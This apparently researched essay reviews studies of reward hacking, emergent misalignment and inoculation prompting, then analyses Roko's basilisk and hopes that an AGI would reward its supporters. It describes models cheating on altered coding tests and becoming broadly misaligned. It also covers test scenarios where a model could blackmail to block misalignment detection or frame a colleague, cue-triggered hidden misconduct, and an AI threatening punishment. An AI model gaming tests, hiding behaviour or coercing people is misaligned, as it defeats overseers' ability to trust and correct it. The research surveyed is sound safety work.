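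Anthropic found that awareness is lower in ordinary use, which suggests that the assumption weakens outside training. Claude Fable 5.2 fits this too, since it took a tempting shortcut much more often when nobody had told it that the environment was measuring agents' behaviour. Neither finding shows what a model would do if it were certain that nobody would score its work. Researchers can't easily find out, because they would have to observe the model without giving it any reason to suspect it was being observed.

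## Does rewarding one narrow behaviour change conduct elsewhere?

Højmark and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat on coding tests, it also became more responsive to a grader's preferences in code style. That change stayed within programming, but in other cases, training language models on a single fault has made them behave badly in unrelated situations.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. The researchers finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. On new coding tasks, the finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of ordinary questions, for example recommending crimes, praising Nazi ideology or declaring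 that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the finetuned model's rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault produces bad conduct in unrelated situations.

This training used no numerical reward, because the model learned to reproduce supplied answers. But the update has the same form as the basic policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for each supplied answer, so reward might have similar effects.

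In a comparison set, the answers were the same but the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Models finetuned on this set did not become misaligned in the same way. Betley and colleagues suspect that the spread depends on the intention the model perceives behind the answers. Security flaws look malicious when slipped into a user's program without warning, but helpful when a teacher asks for them.

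In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues looked for the same effect from reward hacking. They finetuned models on toy conversations in which an assistant exploits the way its answers are scored, often on tasks that don't involve computers. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), the models also exploited the scoring of new tasks, including more realistic ones, and some, but not all, became misaligned in other ways.

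Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned three newer open models on the dataset and got similarly mixed results. On a scale of metric-gaming from 0 to 1, the finetuned Qwen scored 0.78, Gemma 0.81 and OLMo 0.44. The researchers then asked the models general questions with prompts that invited reward hacking. Qwen's rate of misaligned answers rose from 12% before finetuning to 30% after. Gemma's rose only from 12% to 13%, although it had learned to game metrics as thoroughly as Qwen, and OLMo's stayed at zero.

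### Cheating with and without permission

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning has this effect. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong. A correct program would fail, so the model had to cheat to pass. It could end the program before the tests ran or write in the answers the tests checked for, and the prompt described both tricks. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. In control runs, neither trick worked.

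Jose and Stastny then gave the models three tests of misalignment. In the first, another AI acted out 101 scenarios and scored the model on eight kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving a user. In the second, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In the third, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. The overall score was the average of ten numbers, eight from the first test and one from each of the others.

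Models that learned to cheat scored higher on misalignment than models that did not, but changing the training prompt largely prevented this. One version told the model that its only goal was to get past the grading script. Another asked it to cheat at every opportunity, because this would help the developers understand their environments, and called this "helpful, aligned behavior". Models trained with these prompts still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to. Using such prompts is called inoculation prompting.

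Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same idea in advance. They finetuned it on about 56,000 invented documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses, mixed with an equal number of ordinary documents. The model began to praise reward hacking, even when another AI argued against it, and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. It then went through the same reinforcement learning, without the permissive prompts, and became more misaligned than the original model had. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the original model's five. If the finetuning had no effect, its four runs would have the four highest scores by chance only 1 time in 126.

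The blackmail test complicates this comparison, because the documents alone raised the model's score on it from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny therefore also calculated the average without that test:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama finetuned on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

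The increase was four times as large in the model that had learned from the documents. That model also learned to cheat sooner, but this did not give it more training in cheating. This is because the algorithm compares answers to the same problem and makes almost no change to the model once they all succeed. The table also shows that much of the original model's misalignment appeared on the blackmail test. Without that test, the model showed little misalignment that a permissive prompt could prevent.

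Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents made things worse because Llama had already learned from ordinary text to associate reward hacking with misconduct, and finetuning on documents can add an association more easily than it can remove one. To test whether documents can add an association, they finetuned a model on 19,000 documents claiming that AIs that hack rewards judge right and wrong by consequences. After the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it gave such reasons much more often on ethical questions. Neither the documents alone nor learning to cheat alone had much effect.

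The claim about removing an association has less support because it rests on one set of documents. The example printed in the paper praises AIs that find loopholes and tell their developers about them. A model that quietly ends a program before the tests run is using a loophole without reporting it. The documents may therefore have taught the model that reporting a loophole is good, but not that using one is acceptable.

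### When cheating does not spread

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in the company's training environments led to broad misalignment. Inoculation prompting, which uses prompts that permit the hacking, reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only on some tests and in some runs.

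Golechha and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters six times, each time with a different prompt, and found no measurable benefit from inoculation. On the blackmail and framing tests, misalignment was highest with prompts that allowed or requested cheating. This is weak evidence against the technique, because each prompt had only one run and there was little misalignment to prevent. In the main experiment, the same model's overall misalignment score was only 4.3% at the same training settings. When a reader of their post asked how much to conclude from these runs, the answer was also that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to say much.

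Yudelson and Ivanov found even less spread when they trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments without telling them that any tricks existed. Both models found many tricks, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. Yet training did not noticeably raise either model's scores on tests of wider misalignment. Both models can become misaligned, as they do when finetuned on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of tricks rather than a new character.

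They also tried the opposite of inoculation, telling gpt-oss-120b partway through training that cheating was evil and that it must never do it. Cheating dropped temporarily, then returned, but wider misalignment did not appear. If framing alone decided how far cheating spreads, this prompt should have increased misalignment. However, the model had already learned to cheat by then, and the warning never appeared in its reasoning.

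### How a prompt can limit what a model learns

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. After training, without the instruction, the model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, learning also depends on surprise.

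A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time, and training continues until it cheats 99% of the time. Its log-odds of cheating have to rise by 6.8, from −2.2 to 4.6. If an instruction to cheat in the prompt already raises the rate to 90%, the log-odds start at 2.2 and need to rise by only 2.4 to reach the same point. Even if everything the model learned still applies without the instruction, its log-odds are then −2.2 + 2.4, or 0.2, so it cheats 55% of the time instead of 99%. If half of what it learned depends on the instruction, the rate is 27%.

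The second group's results partly fit this explanation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on programs that gave the expected answer to one visible test and failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the models later cheated less and solved more problems correctly. Prompts that were better at eliciting an unwanted behaviour before training were generally better at preventing models from learning it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, some prompts worked well even though none had elicited any cheating before training, which this explanation can't account for.

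### Bad conduct that needs a cue

If part of what a model learns is tied to the prompt, a similar prompt may bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with three common remedies for emergent misalignment.

Mixing good examples with the bad ones is a partial remedy, because the model can still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the bad examples. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt told it to format its answers as Python code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned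 when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Another remedy is to finetune on harmless conversations afterwards. After 10,000 of them, misaligned answers had almost disappeared, and the rate rose only to 0.41% even with the Python format. This leaves much less misalignment than mixing does.

The third remedy is inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that makes it take on the persona of Hitler when a question comes with a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. When they added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler. The rate was close to 100% when the prompt included that sentence again. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some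 models.

The comparison set in which users asked for insecure code has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models finetuned on it seemed well-behaved on ordinary questions, but they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came in a note about preparing a class. The teaching context in the training requests apparently confined much of the bad conduct to similar requests rather than preventing it altogether.

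These experiments used finetuning on fixed answers, and the problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt, then tested it with the same prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the trivia answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models may therefore have less hidden misconduct than the models in these experiments, but low scores on three tests can't rule it out.

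Developers could try to make the cue harder for users to reproduce. Africa and Holmes replaced the inoculation prompt with an invented word that they removed from the model's vocabulary before release, so users could not type it. On the reward hacking dataset, Qwen then gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time when prompts invited cheating, compared with 14.7% after inoculation in plain English. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour without removing it. The method also failed to prevent flattery and harassment.

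### Did the reward reinforce the same behaviour?

In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models earned the same reward for the same tricks, but the effect on their other conduct depended on the prompt. This effect could not have been predicted from the rewarded acts alone. Similarly, children who received a certificate for drawing lost interest in drawing only if adults had promised it beforehand.

A defender of reward explanations can reply that the prompt changed which behaviour was reinforced. On this view, the reward strengthened obedience when the model had permission to cheat, and unrequested cheating when it did not. The policy-gradient formula supports this reply, because it makes a rewarded action more likely in a particular situation, which includes the prompt. The prompt can also change how the model reasons before it cheats. One model may reason that it is helping to test the environment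 and another that it is getting away with something, and the reward strengthens whichever reasoning led to the cheating.

This is a good reply, but it makes explaining behaviour by reward much more demanding, because the record now has to include every prompt and the model's reasoning as well as its acts and rewards. Outcomes alone can mislead even when they are all good. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that a model can become more inclined to hack even when the outcomes in its training data are labelled perfectly. In a later analysis, 32% of the reasoning in that data stated an intention to pass the tests.

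The reply also doesn't cover the model finetuned on documents. It had the same problems, prompt and rewards as the original model, and both ended up cheating almost every time, but the finetuned model's score rose four times as much. A defender could say that the documents changed what cheating meant to the model. But to predict the result, an observer would have to know that meaning before training began, and the model's favourable opinion of cheating would have led to the wrong prediction.

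The reply also depends on describing the reinforced behaviour correctly in advance. Someone who thought that the persona training had reinforced "adopting an unexpected character when told to" would not have predicted that telling the model never to do so would bring the persona back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in small Qwen models, a prompt was more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour if it put the network in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did, although the study found only a correlation. To use this measure, an observer would have to examine the network as well as its training record.

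## Would a future AGI reward its supporters and punish its opponents?

In training, a reward follows an act and changes what the learner does next. Some people expect a future AGI to use a different kind of reward and punishment, for what humans did before it existed. If they are right, anyone who hears about AGI today has a reason to help build it, or at least not to oppose it.

### A church for an AI

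Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who co-founded Google's self-driving car project, registered a church called Way of the Future in California in 2015 to help create and worship "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". Two years later, he told the press that machines would certainly become smarter than people and take charge, and that he expected a superintelligence to favour those who had helped it to power. "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" he asked in an interview with Wired that Gizmodo quoted. He said people feed and groom their pets, but he didn't want to end up as an animal that bites. He also compared AI to a difficult child, and doubted that "when the tables are turned" it would be friendly to people who had been aggressive towards it.

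He revived the church in 2023 with much the same outlook. According to EnterpriseAM, he hopes people can make themselves endearing enough for the AI to want to look after them.

### Roko's argument

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that even a benevolent AI might punish people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had proposed designing an AI to do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Such an AI could save many of the about 150,000 people who die every day, so it would want to have been built as early as possible. Roko wrote that it might therefore "have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew that humanity was in danger and gave less than all their spare income to prevent it. It would not punish people who had never thought about the matter.

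The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because just reading it seemed to put the reader at risk. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this design, although popular accounts often present the argument as a way to frighten people into donating.

### A prediction in place of a lesson

Levandowski expects the AI to treat friends better than enemies because of its character, as many people do. Roko's AI has no grudge and punishes people only to influence what they did earlier. Conditioning can't do that, because the punishment would come decades too late to teach the donors anything. They might even be dead, in which case the AI would punish a simulation of them. The threat could affect their donations only if they predicted it, so Roko needed a theory that gives an AI a reason to carry out a threat after the threat has had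 its effect.

Roko found one in the debate over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly offers a player two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, the player should take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. But if the predictions are right 99% of the time, players who take both average $11,000, while players who take only the opaque box average $990,000.

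*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent following the theory treats its decision as the output of a computation that an accurate predictor has in effect already run. The agent chooses the output with the best consequences, given that every run of the computation produces the same output. Two such agents can cooperate without communicating if each knows enough about how the other reasons.

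Roko applied this across time. If a person in 2010 could work out exactly what the AI would decide, its decision would already have influenced them. If they foresaw that the AI would punish them for not donating, they would donate. An AI that followed causal decision theory would have no reason to punish anyone.

### What punishing would gain

Suppose that one person's help is worth 10 to the AI, and that punishing one person costs it 1 in resources. Once the AI exists, its payoffs are:

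| | The person helped | The person did not help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI punishes those who did not help | 10 | −1 |
| AI punishes nobody | 10 | 0 |

The AI cannot now move anyone from the right-hand column to the left, so punishing gains it nothing and lowers its payoff by 1 for each person who did not help. Commenters on LessWrong made this objection to Roko, and Yudkowsky later called it the most blatant obstacle to the argument.

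The comparison in the table changes if the AI chooses one policy for all cases at once. Suppose 10% of people would help an AI that never punished. Its average payoff would be 0.1 × 10, or 1 per person. If punishing those who didn't help raised the share to 50%, the average would be 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1, or 4.5. Punishing would be the better policy if it raised the share above about 18%.

However, the share of people who help has to depend on what the AI will actually do, not on what people have heard about it. If half of all people help because they read a frightening post, they help whether or not the AI carries out its threat. An AI that then punishes nobody earns 5 per person instead of 4.5. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2014, arguing that a blackmailing AI would much rather have people believe its threat than spend resources on punishment, and that nobody on Earth knew enough about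 such an AI to tell whether it would carry out the threat.

Yudkowsky's reasoning about threats also applies to Levandowski's hopes. An AI in power has already received its supporters' help, so if it cares only about its own interests, it has no reason to reward them.

### Ways to rescue the threat

A defender of the argument could say that an earlier commitment binds the AI. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) discusses a traveller stranded in the desert and a driver who will help only if the traveller pays once they reach town. A traveller who follows causal decision theory will see no reason to pay once in town. The driver knows this and leaves, so the traveller would be better off if they could remove the option of not paying. A traveller who follows functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's theory, will pay, so a driver who can predict this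 will stop. The paper calls this "costless commitment" and adds that it works better the more accurately the other party can predict.

In Roko's story, the human is in the driver's position and has to predict the decisions of a machine that nobody has designed, so costless commitment is nearly useless to the AI. The AI also can't make an ordinary commitment before it exists. Its designers could build one in, but Yudkowsky wrote that if he expected a design to torture people who had not helped, "I would just build a different AI instead" (quoted in *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki article).

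The same decision theories also help the people under threat. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a blackmailer who can predict how a victim will respond and doesn't threaten those who would refuse to pay. Suppose the victim loses 1 by paying and 1,000 if the threat is carried out. Someone who always pays gets a threat and loses 1, while someone who always refuses gets no threat and loses nothing. Always refusing therefore works out better, even though it seems reckless to someone who has already been threatened. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an agent that resolves in advance to refuse all blackmail of a similar kind, and treats the formal theory behind such a resolution as a research problem.

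In 2010, Yudkowsky advised people to accept deals that benefit both sides and ignore blackmail, though he admitted that nobody had proved this would work. Refusal would not deter an AI that threatened everyone regardless of their response. But such an AI would use resources to punish people whose behaviour it could not influence, so it would not have the motive that Roko proposed.

A third defence is that the AI would punish past opponents to frighten current ones. This doesn't require an unusual decision theory, because the benefit comes after the punishment. If punishing one person used resources worth 1 and won obedience worth 3 from others, the AI would gain 2 overall.

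Securing human obedience is the best reason for an AI to punish anyone, but it fits Roko's story badly. His critics concentrated on other problems. An AI that still needs human obedience is not all-powerful, and it would gain more by punishing the people resisting it at the time. Since the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty does, prompt action against current resistance should work better than torturing someone for not donating in 2010. Punishing past neglect might even encourage resistance, because most people who knew about AGI would already be guilty and would gain nothing by surrendering.

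### Two AIs with opposite demands

The argument resembles Pascal's wager, as *Roko's basilisk* and many other accounts point out. Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because they risk only a finite loss for an infinite reward. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe only for the reward. According to the wiki article, Yudkowsky said in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite aims, and Roko accepted the many-gods objection in 2020.

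Suppose AI A would punish everyone who did not help to build AGI. AI B would punish everyone who did, perhaps because it thinks they gambled with other people's lives. Helping costs a person c, and either punishment would be a loss of L. The expected costs are:

helping: c + P(B) × L

not helping: P(A) × L

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that each AI will come to power. Helping is the better choice only if (P(A) − P(B)) × L is greater than c. If both probabilities are one in a million, the two threats cancel out however terrible the punishment is, and the person is better off by c if they don't help.

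However, the two risks cancel only if they are almost equal. Let c be 1 and L be 10 million, and suppose that A has two chances in a million and B has one. The expected loss is then 20 from not helping and 11 from helping, so the person should help. The many-gods objection therefore defeats the argument only for someone who has no reason to think A more likely than B.

One reason a believer might offer is that people who fear A will help to build it, which makes A more likely to exist. But fear could just as easily have the opposite effect. One commenter told Roko that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead of more donations. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. An important difference from Pascal's wager is that people could avoid A's punishment by all refusing to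 build it, whereas refusing to worship Pascal's God would not stop God from existing.

Levandowski faces the same uncertainty about what an AI would want. *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* (Valentino, 2024) suggests that an AI god might be displeased with him for closing his church.

A related puzzle, Pascal's mugging, replaces the infinite stakes with very large finite ones. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes someone threatening to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless an AGI that values only paperclips hands over a few resources. The AGI might give in even if it thought the threat had only one chance in a trillion of being real. The paper suggests that the AGI might want to change its own goals so that such threats no longer worked.

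One such change is to limit how bad the agent can consider any outcome. If a threatened harm is 10¹⁵ times as bad as complying and has a probability of 10⁻¹², the expected harm is 1,000 times as bad as complying. If no outcome can count as more than a million times as bad as complying, the expected harm falls to a millionth of the harm of complying, and the agent can ignore the threat. The drawback is that the agent also stops caring whether a disaster beyond the limit gets worse.

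### Borrowed from training and from politics

Psychologists count a consequence as a reward or punishment only if it reaches a learner who will act again. If a future AGI favoured its supporters or harmed its opponents, it would do so after their chance to help had passed, so its treatment of them would be neither a reward nor a punishment by this definition.

*Roko's basilisk* similarly notes that the usual reasons for punishing people, such as deterrence and rehabilitation, don't seem to apply here. A promised reward can affect behaviour only through people's belief in it, as when a neighbour starts weeding to win a cash prize. The basilisk's critics don't put it this way, but it follows that experiments on rats or language models are no evidence that an AGI would keep such a promise, because they test the effects of rewards that somebody delivered.

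This story gives the AGI the motives of a human ruler. A new king rewards his supporters because he will need them again, because other people are watching, and perhaps because he is grateful. An AGI without rivals would not have the first two reasons. Loosemore had made a similar complaint, that stories about AGI gave a superhuman machine too simple a motive.

Whether an AGI would feel anything like gratitude depends on how people build it. If Byrnes is right that it will lack human social drives, it should feel neither gratitude nor resentment. A system that learned from human writing might imitate both. *Basilisk-lite* (datawitch, 2026) reports that a few people avoid AI because they fear that future models will judge them for how they treated current ones. datawitch, who had sworn at early Claude models and used jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), later asked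 newer models to read the transcripts. Claude Mythos consistently condemned the jailbreaks but was more forgiving of the swearing. datawitch concluded that the fear is greatly exaggerated. The test is only partly reassuring, because a model may be more polite to a user than it would be if it had power over them.

In *AGI Is Sacred*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects to the common picture of AGI as a single system that has no internal conflicts, keeps the same values forever and never becomes obsolete. He compares this to the way believers came to describe God as perfect in every respect. He expects competing organisations to build and replace many specialised AI systems, as they do with other software.

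Levandowski's and Roko's stories both depend heavily on the scenario Hanson rejects. If there are many AI systems, someone who helped build one may find that a different one is in charge, or that the owners of the one they helped build have replaced it with a version that owes nobody anything.

### AGI as religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats expectations about a superintelligence as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in a setting that people regard as secular. She finds this especially interesting on LessWrong, whose members aim to perfect human rationality and contrast it with religion. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, calls the basilisk's punishment "AI hell" in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He thinks that people in technology reuse religious ideas because humans evolved these patterns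 to cope with anxiety about death and the future.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, is more concerned about power. He told Valentino that it is worrying when a group attaches punishment to what people do or fail to do. He was also troubled that Levandowski presented himself as the AI's messenger, because this gives his words the authority of a god.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum treated the resemblance as evidence about whether the forecasts are true. Many people have predicted that a godlike being would soon arrive and bring heaven on earth if humans prepared properly, or ruin if they did not. Such predictions have rarely come true. One reader replied that AGI forecasts could equally be grouped with warnings about new technology, such as a physicist's 1942 warning that atomic weapons were coming. The reader also imagined an Aztec ruler in 1519 who hears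 that strangers have landed in giant boats and that some priests think a god has returned. Because the priests have often been wrong, the ruler ignores the report and soon loses the empire.

The reply is right that a forecast can resemble a religious prophecy and still be true. But in the Aztec example, real boats had arrived, though no god had returned. A forecast about AGI can also be right in one part and wrong in another. Rapid progress in AI is good evidence that very capable systems are possible, but not that such a system would sort people into friends and enemies. The religious parallels plausibly explain why people expect it to.

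### Has anyone acted on it?

Levandowski's promise seems to have influenced very few people. Valentino reports that Way of the Future declared no activities, income or expenses between 2015 and 2017 and never had a place of worship. Levandowski later closed it and gave its $175,172 to a civil rights legal fund. When he revived it, he said that a couple of thousand people had joined. Apart from legal filings and articles, the only trace Valentino could find online was a Reddit group with 342 members, and it was unclear whether Levandowski was involved.

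The basilisk frightened more people, though it doesn't seem to have turned them into supporters. Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post within hours, saying it had caused some readers psychological harm, and banned the topic for about five years. He later said he had never thought Roko's scenario was correct, but had worried that some variant might be dangerous. The ban attracted attention and made it harder for anxious readers to find the counterarguments. According to *Roko's basilisk*, some of them wrote to the wiki's editors for help.

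Epstein describes the basilisk as a larger and more influential belief community than Way of the Future. A 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers suggests that few of them believed in it. Of the 1,469 people who said whether Roko's argument was correct, 75 (5%) said yes, including eight who had also said they didn't know what the argument was. Another 23% thought the argument was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply. About 21% of respondents had felt some anxiety about it. When asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 804 people reported some worry. Of these, 711 said an hour or less and six said nine months or more.

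Believers were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but they gave only about 5% of the money, roughly in proportion to their numbers. The threat may not explain their higher donation rate. The survey's organiser thought that people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate and to feel anxious about the basilisk. The respondents were also self-selected, and a few false answers could have changed the donation figures considerably.

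Roko later wished he had never encountered these ideas, and the people datawitch describes avoided AI out of fear. Reactions like these would make the threat counterproductive. If a policy of punishment lowered the share of people who helped from 10% to 5%, the AI's net gain per person would be 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45, compared with 1 if it punished nobody.
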